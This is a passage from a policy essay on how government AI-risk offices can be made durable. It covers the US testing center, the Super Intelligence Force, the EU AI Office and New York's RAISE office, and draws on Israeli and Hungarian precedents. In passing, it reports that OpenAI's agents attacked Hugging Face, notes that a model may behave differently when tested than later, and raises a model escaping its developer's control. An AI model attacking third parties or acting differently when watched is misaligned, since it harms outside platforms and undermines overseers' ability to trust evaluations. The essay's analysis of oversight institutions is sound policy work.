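Control of the center has also shifted. On 12 October the news site The Information reported that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the President's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. According to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relayed the story, a Commerce Department official said that Lutnick had invited the two men six months earlier to help manage the center. A White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department was the reason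 for bringing the center's leaders closer to decisions on AI.

In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics feared this would politicise the center's findings or lead it to soften them to suit the industry. Supporters thought being closer to the President might bring the center more influence and money.

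The supporters are right that a testing center can achieve little if nobody in the White House listens to it. But the arrangement resembles Hungary's merger, which left the specialist as a deputy who could still advise but depended on a superior to act. Hungary at least set out the new relationship in a statute, so anyone could see which powers the deputy had lost.

The center has also stopped publishing its evaluations, and members of Congress began asking why in August. Broadband Breakfast's coverage includes no White House answer to questions about this. Some results could help attackers, so there may be good reason to keep them secret. But the center has only soft powers, and without publication its influence depends on officials who read its reports privately and are free to ignore them.

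### Bills to put the center into law

Several members of Congress have tried to establish the center in law. A Senate committee approved one bill by voice vote in 2024, but it went no further. Four senators, two from each party, reintroduced a version in February 2026. Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a much longer draft bill, the Great American AI Act, in June. It would authorise $100 million a year for the center from 2027 to 2029 (FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*).

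A shorter bill by Obernolte, H.R. 9363, made the most progress. The House science committee approved it unanimously in late June, with $20 million a year for the center. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that Obernolte proposed raising this to $100 million but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew what the center would need. The committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, would have supported the higher figure. Congress had given the center $10 million in each of the three years to 2026, so its budget fell slightly in real terms.

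Early in 2026 Kratsios told Obernolte's hearing that writing the center into law was an important part of the Trump administration's agenda, though he wanted the center to concentrate on technical standards. In July he also supported more money for testing models, the same week OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He said the government struggled to recruit experts who could earn far more in private companies.

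None of the bills had become law by November 2026. Any that do not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The bills had sponsors or votes from both parties, so the change of majority need not hurt them. Trump can still veto a law that limits his control of the center, and Democrats alone will not have the two-thirds of each chamber needed to override him.

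Obernolte argues for a statute because he thinks a new agency under every administration is unhealthy and the work needs continuity. A statute would help, because the commerce secretary could no longer abolish the center or change its statutory mission. It would not guarantee funding, which the US Office of Technology Assessment lost in 1995, and it might not keep the center active either.

The National AI Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts created by Congress, held no public meeting between Trump's return to office and late February 2026, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill to establish AI standards, testbeds gets renewed*. The law that created it remained in force, as Israel's did while the commissioner's post was vacant.

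### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump confirmed on 4 October that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, would lead the new Super Intelligence Force. He had promised a body modelled on the Space Force, the military branch that Congress created by statute in his first term. But the new body is a task force that the President can dissolve.

Trump gave the Force the job of keeping the United States ahead in AI and protecting the interests of all Americans. Clayton sees no conflict between these aims. He told the Wall Street Journal that being second would increase the risks, particularly from adversaries, and that being first would help the country deal with them (Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026)). This is a serious argument if the main danger comes from other countries, but it is weaker for accidents caused by American companies' own systems, because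 a government trying to stay ahead has a reason to avoid slowing those companies down.

The Force has 120 days to report to the President on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and possible harm from overregulation. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the charter also covers whether AI companies should have a legal duty to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards. Clayton's three vice-chairs are the head of the Federal Trade Commission, the head of the federal personnel office and the Pentagon's technology chief. They can use their own agencies to act on what they learn, which gives the Force more practical weight than its legal position would suggest.

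Trahan objected that the plan had no authorisation from Congress and no lasting strategy. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, argued that appointing intelligence and defence officials makes model safety a matter of executive secrecy and pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

The Force is also poorly placed to outlast Trump's administration. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, but they belong to the same administration. A successor from the other party could end the Force without a vote, as a new French government let Cousteau's council lapse.

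### The EU AI Office

The European Commission, the EU's executive, created the AI Office by a decision of January 2024. The EU then adopted the AI Act, which makes the Commission responsible for supervising general-purpose AI models, which can do many different jobs. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from the developers of these models, test a model itself, require a company to restrict or withdraw one, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

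These powers go well beyond Shoham's right to ask for time or Fülöp's right to go to court. But they belong to the Commission, because Article 3 of the Act defines references to the AI Office as references to the Commission. If the Commission dissolved the office, another department would have to take over its duties. The Commission could drop those duties only if the European Parliament and the member states' governments agreed to change the law.

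In its June 2023 negotiating position, the European Parliament asked for an independent AI office with legal personality. The final law instead placed the office inside the Commission, which appoints its head and can move them to another post. The office therefore has no protection from its superiors. If commissioners wanted to avoid a quarrel with the US government over an American company, they could decide not to open a case, and the head of the office could not go to court to force them to open one.

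The Commission has to answer to the European Parliament, which can question it, and an expert panel can alert the office to models that the panel considers a risk to the whole EU. After such an alert, the Commission would find it harder to claim not to have known about a problem, but it would still decide what to do.

### New York's office

New York is creating its office through the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025. The office belongs to the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, and will publish an annual report. From 1 January 2027, the largest AI developers must publish plans for managing severe risks and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

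The governor appoints the head of the department with the state senate's consent and can dismiss that person at will, so the office's leadership is no safer than that of the American center. Its tasks are safer, because the governor would need the legislature to repeal them. The department pays for most of its existing work by charging the firms it supervises. If it funds the AI office the same way, the office would be less exposed to the state's yearly budget disputes.

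The greater danger comes from Washington. Trump signed an order in December 2025 aimed at overriding state AI laws. The draft Great American AI Act would also stop states from regulating the development of the most advanced models, for three years according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). States could still regulate models after their release. If Congress passed the act, New York might keep its office but lose part of the office's work, even if the state's politicians still supported it.

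The same draft would therefore strengthen the federal center and weaken state offices. Its supporters can reasonably argue that one national system is easier for companies to follow than fifty. But the center cannot compel anyone, and its guidelines would remain voluntary under the draft. Large developers would, however, have to report serious safety incidents to the federal government.

### Who would protest

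The US center has better-organised supporters than Israel's commission had in 2006. A software industry association and two advocacy groups, the Alliance for Secure AI and Americans for Responsible Innovation, support the Senate bill. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the center more money and support. In Israel, comparable groups appeared only after the office had been empty for four years.

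Company support may not last if the center becomes more demanding. A developer that welcomes expert testers with no power over it may oppose them once they can delay a product. The UK institute is in a similar position because it also depends on companies' cooperation. The EU office needs companies' goodwill less, but because it can fine them, they have more reason to lobby against it.

The private auditors that companies are now hiring could also weaken the case for government testers. Six companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump on 29 September, promising internal controls and independent outside audits. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports that the White House announced in December that the companies would hire the auditors by the end of the year and that a committee to oversee the work would meet by 31 January 2027. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and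 technology organisation, has asked what role this leaves for government testing. A budget committee could ask the same question, just as Rachel Adatto argued in 2010 that a stronger environment ministry had made Israel's commissioner unnecessary. The argument for keeping government testers is that a company can limit a private auditor's access or stop using it, but today the same company can also refuse the US center.

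Ordinary voters may matter more for these bodies than they did for Shoham's office. An NBC exit poll in November 2026 found that more than half of American voters said AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. Those voters may have been thinking of jobs or electricity bills, and few are likely to know the name of a small testing center that has been renamed twice. Congress also has not settled who should take up their concerns. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming Democratic committee leaders were lobbying against a special House panel on AI to protect their committees' authority.

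## What the two cases imply for an office on long-term AI risk

Most of today's government AI bodies could close if a minister decided to end them or a budget left out their funding. Anyone designing a more durable one has to decide what powers to give it. Some proposals would let an AI risk office stop dangerous projects. Others would make it an adviser whose advice the government must answer publicly. Still others would create no office and leave the work to existing regulators.

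### An office that could stop a dangerous project

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked a US Senate subcommittee for an agency that would license the most capable AI systems and could revoke those licences. That September Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed a similar licensing body, independent of the government. The European Commission can already make a company restrict or withdraw a model.

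The best argument for such powers is that advice may come too late. A court can close a polluting factory years after it opens, but a company that has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, cannot take them back once others have copied them.

Competition is another reason, because a company that pauses alone may lose ground to its rivals, so each waits for the others. González-Ricoy explains how an office at arm's length from ministers can help with this kind of problem in climate policy, where companies are more willing to cut emissions if they trust the government to keep its promise. An AI company might similarly accept a delay if it believed its rivals would face the same one. But this works only if companies expect the office to last, so an office that can stop projects needs secure foundations even more than an advisory office does.

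The main argument against letting the office block AI models is that it could wrongly block one that might have helped doctors or researchers, and voters could not remove the official responsible. González-Ricoy also points out that expertise does not determine a person's goals, and that central bankers and judges seem no less partisan than other citizens.

One compromise would be to model an AI office's powers on Fülöp's, which let him force a quick review of a permit and then go to court. The office could be allowed to delay a release for 30 days, and would need a judge's approval to extend the delay. If the office was wrong, the company would lose a month. But judges might find the evidence hard to assess, and González-Ricoy notes that courts have often left complex environmental trade-offs to elected legislatures.

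### An adviser whom the government must answer

In *Longtermist Institutional Reform*, a chapter about the long-term future in general rather than AI, the philosophers John and MacAskill argue that governments should start with softer institutions. They propose research institutes inside government that choose their own subjects and do not answer to existing departments. Professional associations, instead of politicians, could select the researchers, and the legislature might be legally required to read and respond to their advice.

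John and MacAskill think governments could adopt modest reforms now and that later governments would be less likely to repeal these than stronger ones. They cite the Israeli and Hungarian offices as evidence that bodies with a veto or similar powers are "currently too partisan to survive an election cycle". They hope modest institutions will lead to stronger ones, perhaps even a second chamber of parliament devoted to future generations.

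An AI risk office has another reason to start with limited powers. The British and American testers depend on companies to share their models, and companies may share more with people who cannot punish them. The record in climate policy is also somewhat encouraging. Averchenkova and colleagues cite research in several countries which found that independent advisory bodies, such as Britain's Climate Change Committee, had brought long-term thinking into policy. An international network now links 28 such bodies.

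However, the evidence John and MacAskill use is weaker than they suggest. Neither Shoham nor Fülöp had a veto, and "partisan" is a poor description of the Hungarian post, which parliament had approved almost unanimously. They also praise the US Office of Technology Assessment, which had only soft powers. In a 1990 study they cite, 91 per cent of congressional staff found its reports useful or very useful, and according to another analysis, its work on synthetic fuels helped save about 60 billion dollars. Congress still closed it in 1995, and the staff who valued its reports had no vote on the budget.

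A duty to respond to an adviser's reports might make the adviser harder to ignore, depending on what the duty requires. Israel's law made members of parliament debate the commissioner's reports, but nobody had to explain what they would do about them. An AI law could require a named minister to publish a reply within 60 days, and put the subject on parliament's agenda if the minister missed the deadline. It could also require a company that released a model against the office's advice to publish its reasons, since a duty on the government alone would not apply to the people who decided to release the model.

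John and MacAskill also propose statements of how a law will affect later generations, modelled on environmental impact assessments. They cite a British bill introduced by Lord Bird that would make public bodies look at least 25 years ahead. Looking that far ahead would suit a law on AI in schools or the army better than it would suit a single model, which its maker may replace within a year. In a stricter version of the impact statements, legislators would pay an insurance premium to cover the expected damage. The premium may fit AI companies better than legislators, because one that rose with the risk would give a company a reason to reduce the risk before any regulator intervened.

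### Leaving the work to existing regulators

The British government chose this approach in a 2023 white paper, which asked existing regulators to apply five common principles to AI and did not propose a new regulator. A medicines regulator already understands medicines, employs inspectors and has legal powers that companies and courts recognise. An opponent who wanted to end the supervision of AI would have to weaken many bodies that voters value for other reasons. Rachel Adatto's complaint in 2010 that Israel's commission had become superfluous would not apply to these regulators. González-Ricoy adds that every new institution takes money and public attention and may crowd out existing ones, so a government should not create one without a good reason.

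This approach would work poorly for some of the most serious risks because they do not belong to any one industry. A general model that can break into computer networks could threaten hospitals, banks and power stations alike, and a model that escaped its developer's control would not clearly be anyone's responsibility. Each regulator could deal with its own part of the problem without anyone testing the model itself. Hungary's merger also shows the risk of placing a specialist subject inside a large institution, since Fülöp lost most of his staff.

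It would probably be best for existing regulators to supervise particular uses of AI and for a small separate office to study the most capable general models. A law would have to set out what each is responsible for. Similarly, when Ireland created its Just Transition Commission, which advises on fairness in the move away from fossil fuels, it defined how the new body should relate to the existing Climate Change Advisory Council and encouraged the two to cooperate.

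The Israeli and Hungarian cases can help in choosing the rules that determine whether an office survives, but they cannot show which of these approaches would reduce the risks most.

### An example: a term that ends just after an election

Suppose a country's AI risk commissioner has a five-year term that ends on 30 June, six weeks after an election. The winning party said during the campaign that the office was driving away investment, but it has not prepared a bill to abolish it. The office's 30 employees are halfway through testing a model that a company wants to release in September. Only the commissioner can sign legal demands for information.

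| Default rule | On 1 July | What the government must do to end the office | What happens to the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The post lapses | Nobody can sign demands | Nothing | The company can stop cooperating |
| A deputy serves on | The deputy signs them | Repeal the law or cut the budget | It continues |
| An outside panel appoints | A new commissioner signs them | Repeal the law or cut the budget | It continues under someone new to the case |

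If the post lapses, the government does not have to explain anything. Employees start to leave over the summer, and the government can then say that the office produces nothing. Gafni made a similar argument in 2010, citing the Knesset's failure to fill the post as a reason to abolish it. Supporters would need a majority and parliamentary time to reverse this, while opponents would only have to wait. The rule lets newly elected members decide whether to continue the office, but they could do that by voting.

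A rule that the deputy stays on after the head leaves may be less safe than it looks. Israel's substitute rule was a version of this, and it failed because it relied on the Speaker to name the substitute from a staff that soon dispersed.

The AI law in the example could avoid this by making the commissioner choose a deputy in the first month. The deputy would take over automatically at midnight on 30 June with the same powers, and the deputy and staff would keep their jobs until a new commissioner took office. A general promise of an acting head is not enough. According to the ICL Project's text of the *Basic Law*, Israel's State Comptroller must have an acting replacement when unable to work, but an ordinary law decides how and for how long, so the protection depends on the details of that law.

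A deputy could also remain "acting" for the whole parliamentary term. The government could replace that person at any time with someone it preferred, so the deputy would have reason to be careful about criticising ministers. After six months, someone other than the government should be able to make the appointment.

Israel's outside panel also depended on the Speaker, who never set it up. In the example, the panel could include the auditor general, a senior judge and the president of the national academy of sciences, who would hold their seats because of their other jobs. They would meet in March without needing an invitation and choose a commissioner by 1 June.

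The new government would then have a commissioner it had not chosen, probably until the next election. Avigdor Yitzhaki hurried in 2006 because he faced the prospect of a protected commissioner, so an outside appointment might provoke a repeal bill, though the government would have to defend the bill in a public vote. Levin would also have disliked the rule, since unelected people would be choosing another unelected person. Parliament could answer part of this objection by choosing from the panel's shortlist, with the panel's first choice taking office only if parliament missed the deadline.

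Combining the rules would probably work best in the example. The deputy would take over on 1 July, and parliament would have six months to choose from the shortlist. If it did not choose, the panel's first choice would become commissioner.

Changing the length of the term would help less than it seems. Fülöp's six-year term was due to end in May 2014, a month after a Hungarian election, so his office might have faced the same difficulty even without the merger. Successive five-year terms would end at different points in the four-year parliamentary cycle and coincide with an election about once every 20 years, but early elections would disrupt this pattern.

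Averchenkova and colleagues suggest giving an office several members so that it does not depend on one person's popularity. If an AI board had five members, one left each year, and the government refused to replace them, three would remain after two years. With a quorum of three, the board could keep working for more than two years, until the third member left.

### Who pays, and whom the head works under

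An office that survives a vacancy can still lose its funding. González-Ricoy lists parliamentary control of the budget among the ways to hold independent officials to account, but the same control lets members of parliament punish an office for its opinions. He notes that special funds and earmarked taxes make it easier to notice when politicians divert the money. An AI office could receive a fixed levy on the largest developers through such a fund. Parliament would have to set the rate in law, because officials who negotiated it with the companies every year would have a reason to please them.

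Averchenkova and colleagues recommend enough guaranteed money to preserve independence, but suggest starting with a small budget and increasing it later to avoid political opposition. Starting small is difficult for an AI office because people who can test advanced models often earn far more in private companies. An office that paid competitive salaries would invite the complaint Dalia Itzik made in 2006, when members could not agree on how much the commission cost. An AI office should publish audited accounts and salary bands every year to make its cost harder for opponents to exaggerate.

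The Hungarian deputy post shows that a specialist post can survive under someone else's authority. But the Commissioner's petition on clear-cutting came four years after the decree, and an AI warning that took that long would concern models no longer in use. If a small country cannot afford a separate AI office, it could put an AI commissioner inside its audit office or data protection authority. The commissioner would need a separate budget line and the right to publish findings and go to court without the signature of the host body's head.

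### What the office should cover

Israel's commission could probably have taken up AI without a change in the law, because its list of subjects in the Knesset's *חוק הכנסת (תיקון מס' 14)* (2001) included technology. The Knesset bill of 2021 had a shorter list of examples that did not mention technology. The bill also defined future generations as people not yet born who would belong to the country's population. This definition would be a mistake for an AI risk office, which would have to consider people alive today who might be harmed next year.

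AI affects so many parts of life that an office responsible for all of it would have a remit at least as wide as Shoham's. Inbal Gavrieli's suggestion that he concentrate on irreversible damage is a better starting point. An AI office could limit itself to harm that is severe, widespread and hard to undo, whatever kind of AI system caused it. Other bodies would then handle cheating in schools, copyright and most disputes about jobs.

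A narrow remit also has drawbacks. When Britain's institute dropped bias from its work, it annoyed organisations that might otherwise have defended it. González-Ricoy notes that a narrow remit makes officials more accountable but less able to respond to new information. Parliament could keep the remit narrow but let one of its committees add subjects, as the Israeli law did.

### Separating findings from judgements

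Yariv Levin wanted forecasts from experts but not their opinions. Testers could partly meet this demand. Suppose they estimate that an AI model creates a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of an outbreak that kills a million people. That is an average of 1,000 deaths a year. The estimate may be very uncertain, but it is a claim about the world. Whether the model's benefits justify the risk is a political question, and so is whether a small chance of a million deaths is worse than 1,000 separate deaths each year.

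Elected members could answer part of this question in advance by setting a limit, so that the office would only report whether a model had crossed it. González-Ricoy describes a similar proposal for climate policy, in which emissions limits would change automatically with scientific findings that ministers could not easily manipulate. But AI testing is less settled than climate science. The testers' choice of tasks would affect the result, and a model may behave differently during a test than it does later, so the office would need to publish its assumptions along with its findings.

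A strict rule against opinions would also make it less useful to require the government to answer its adviser, because the minister would have no advice to accept or reject. The law could instead require the minister to say what the government will do once a model crosses a limit.

John and MacAskill suggest asking citizens to make some of these judgements. Their "futures assembly" would have 50 to 250 randomly chosen members, who would serve for about two years on a salary similar to a legislator's. The assembly could call experts, and its advice would not bind the government. John and MacAskill think governments that ignored the advice would risk their reputations. They consider this an advantage, but Levin disliked the same thing about a commissioner. An assembly of ordinary voters would be easier to defend against his objection, though it would also be unelected.

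### Keeping parties' support, and help from outside

One of the people Averchenkova and her colleague interviewed thought protecting future generations could appeal to the centre-left as social justice, to centrists as good government and to the right as long-term competitiveness. An AI risk office could probably make a similar appeal, although a party that cares most about competitiveness may decide the country needs to develop AI faster.

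Hungary's case shows that a large majority in the founding vote is not enough to protect an office, since Fidesz supported Fülöp's post while in opposition and ended its independence once in government. Parties need a reason to keep supporting an office after they win power. Giving the opposition the chair of the committee that oversees the AI office might help, because the governing party would expect to want the chair itself after losing an election.

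Parliament could also require a two-thirds vote to choose the commissioner, as Hungary does for its deputy. This encourages the parties to agree on someone, but it lets just over a third of the members block every candidate. If the post lapsed whenever there was no agreement, a minority could end the office, so the two-thirds rule is safe only if a deputy can keep the office running during the dispute.

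Law from outside the country could also offer some protection. The EU court's ruling on Hungary's data protection commissioner came too late to save his job, but the court can act faster. In 2018 it ordered Poland to suspend the early retirement of its supreme court judges while the case continued, and Poland reinstated them. The EU's AI Act requires the national authorities that enforce it to be independent and impartial. If a member state gave its AI risk commissioner some of that enforcement work, the commissioner would have a claim to protection under EU law that Fülöp did not have. Britain and the United States have no outside law of this kind.

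### How well the comparison with AI holds

An AI risk office would have a major advantage over the Israeli and Hungarian offices, because some of the people it protected could complain. OpenAI's agents have already attacked Hugging Face, a company with customers, lawyers and access to journalists. González-Ricoy cites the philosopher Anja Karnein's worry that officials might use the supposed interests of future people as an excuse to neglect the living. It would be harder to accuse an AI risk office of this, because it would also protect people alive today.

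But living victims may take the office's time away from rarer and worse dangers. If people call about fraud and hacked accounts every day, a minister will want staff to deal with those calls. The office would also have little evidence that it had prevented a disaster. It could publish a count of near misses, such as dangerous abilities that testers found and companies removed before release. Outsiders could not always check these claims, though, and opponents might say that the company would have found the problem anyway.

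An AI risk office would also differ from the Israeli and Hungarian offices because it would share many concerns with intelligence and defence officials, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. Shoham had little to do with defence, and Fülöp's best-known success was against a military radar station. Support from security officials could protect an AI risk office's budget, since politicians find it harder to cut spending on national security than spending on people not yet born.

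The drawback could be secrecy. Ministers would refuse to share information with an AI office far more often than with Shoham, and security agencies may want some of the AI abilities the office considers dangerous. A good rule for AI would copy the Israeli duty to release the harmless part of a secret file. It would also give a small parliamentary committee the complete findings and require a public summary.

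AI companies could help or harm the office. Fülöp's opponents were mainly local councils and developers with one site to defend, whereas AI companies can pay for national campaigns and hire away the office's best staff. Some of them now support government testing, but they may also welcome licences that smaller rivals cannot afford, so their support does not prove that a proposal is good for the public. The office needs allies that do not sell AI, such as universities, trade unions, insurers and businesses that depend on AI systems.

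The speed of AI development is also both a disadvantage and an advantage for an AI office. By one estimate the Welsh commissioner needed eight years to show results, and an AI office may not have that long. But its predictions will come true or fail sooner. If it says that the next models will be able to carry out a certain kind of attack, everyone may know within a year whether it was right. Shoham could warn about a pension deficit, but most of the people who would pay for it were still children when his term ended.

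Rapid progress in AI also makes detailed laws go out of date. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a model poses serious risks across the EU if its training used more than 10^25 calculations. More efficient training could make that number a poor guide to risk, so the Act lets the European Commission change the threshold without a new law.

### Where an AI office should be easy to change

The same problem is a reason not to protect every part of an AI office. The introduction to the Intergenerational Justice Review's *Constitutions as Intergenerational Contracts* (2016) warns that constitutions can "age poorly", and gives the example of the right to bear a gun, which meant something different in 1790 than it does now that automatic weapons exist. In the same issue, González-Ricoy discusses the danger that hard-to-amend rules will not fit later circumstances. AI rules can become outdated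 in this way within a few years.

Hungary's constitution protects the deputy's post more firmly than the deputy's powers. An AI law should do roughly the opposite, protecting the commissioner's independence during the term, the right to publish findings and the rule that the post is never vacant. It should let parliament easily change the tests, the limits and the department or institution the office belongs to. A future parliament might reasonably move the work to an international body or to existing regulators that had learned to do it well.

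It should also be possible to close the office. It might come under the influence of the largest companies and use its licences to keep out their competitors, or the risks might prove much smaller than people feared. A two-thirds requirement for closure would then protect a bad institution. An ordinary majority should be enough, but closure should require an explicit vote, published reasons and a waiting period of several months. Dov Khenin asked for that kind of delay in 2006, when the Knesset was considering bills about its own workings. González-Ricoy argues that an institution which is too easy to undo may be worse than none, because people invest in reliance on it and lose their investments when it disappears. The waiting period would reduce these losses without making closure impossible.

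Parliament could let the power to stop projects expire after three years unless it voted to renew it, which would force members to consider whether the power was still useful. But opponents could then end it by delaying the vote, much as Itzik ended the Israeli commission by appointing no one. In the 2016 issue, González-Ricoy rejects expiry dates for constitutional provisions partly because they undermine legal certainty. Averchenkova and colleagues recommend regular reviews instead. An AI law could require a review and a vote every three years and keep the power in force until members voted to remove it.

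Emergency powers, however, should expire automatically after a few months. If a government gave the office power to halt AI training across a whole industry after an accident, members of parliament would probably be voting in a hurry and with poor information, and a mistake would affect every company at once. If the danger was still there when the power expired, the government could ask parliament for it again.
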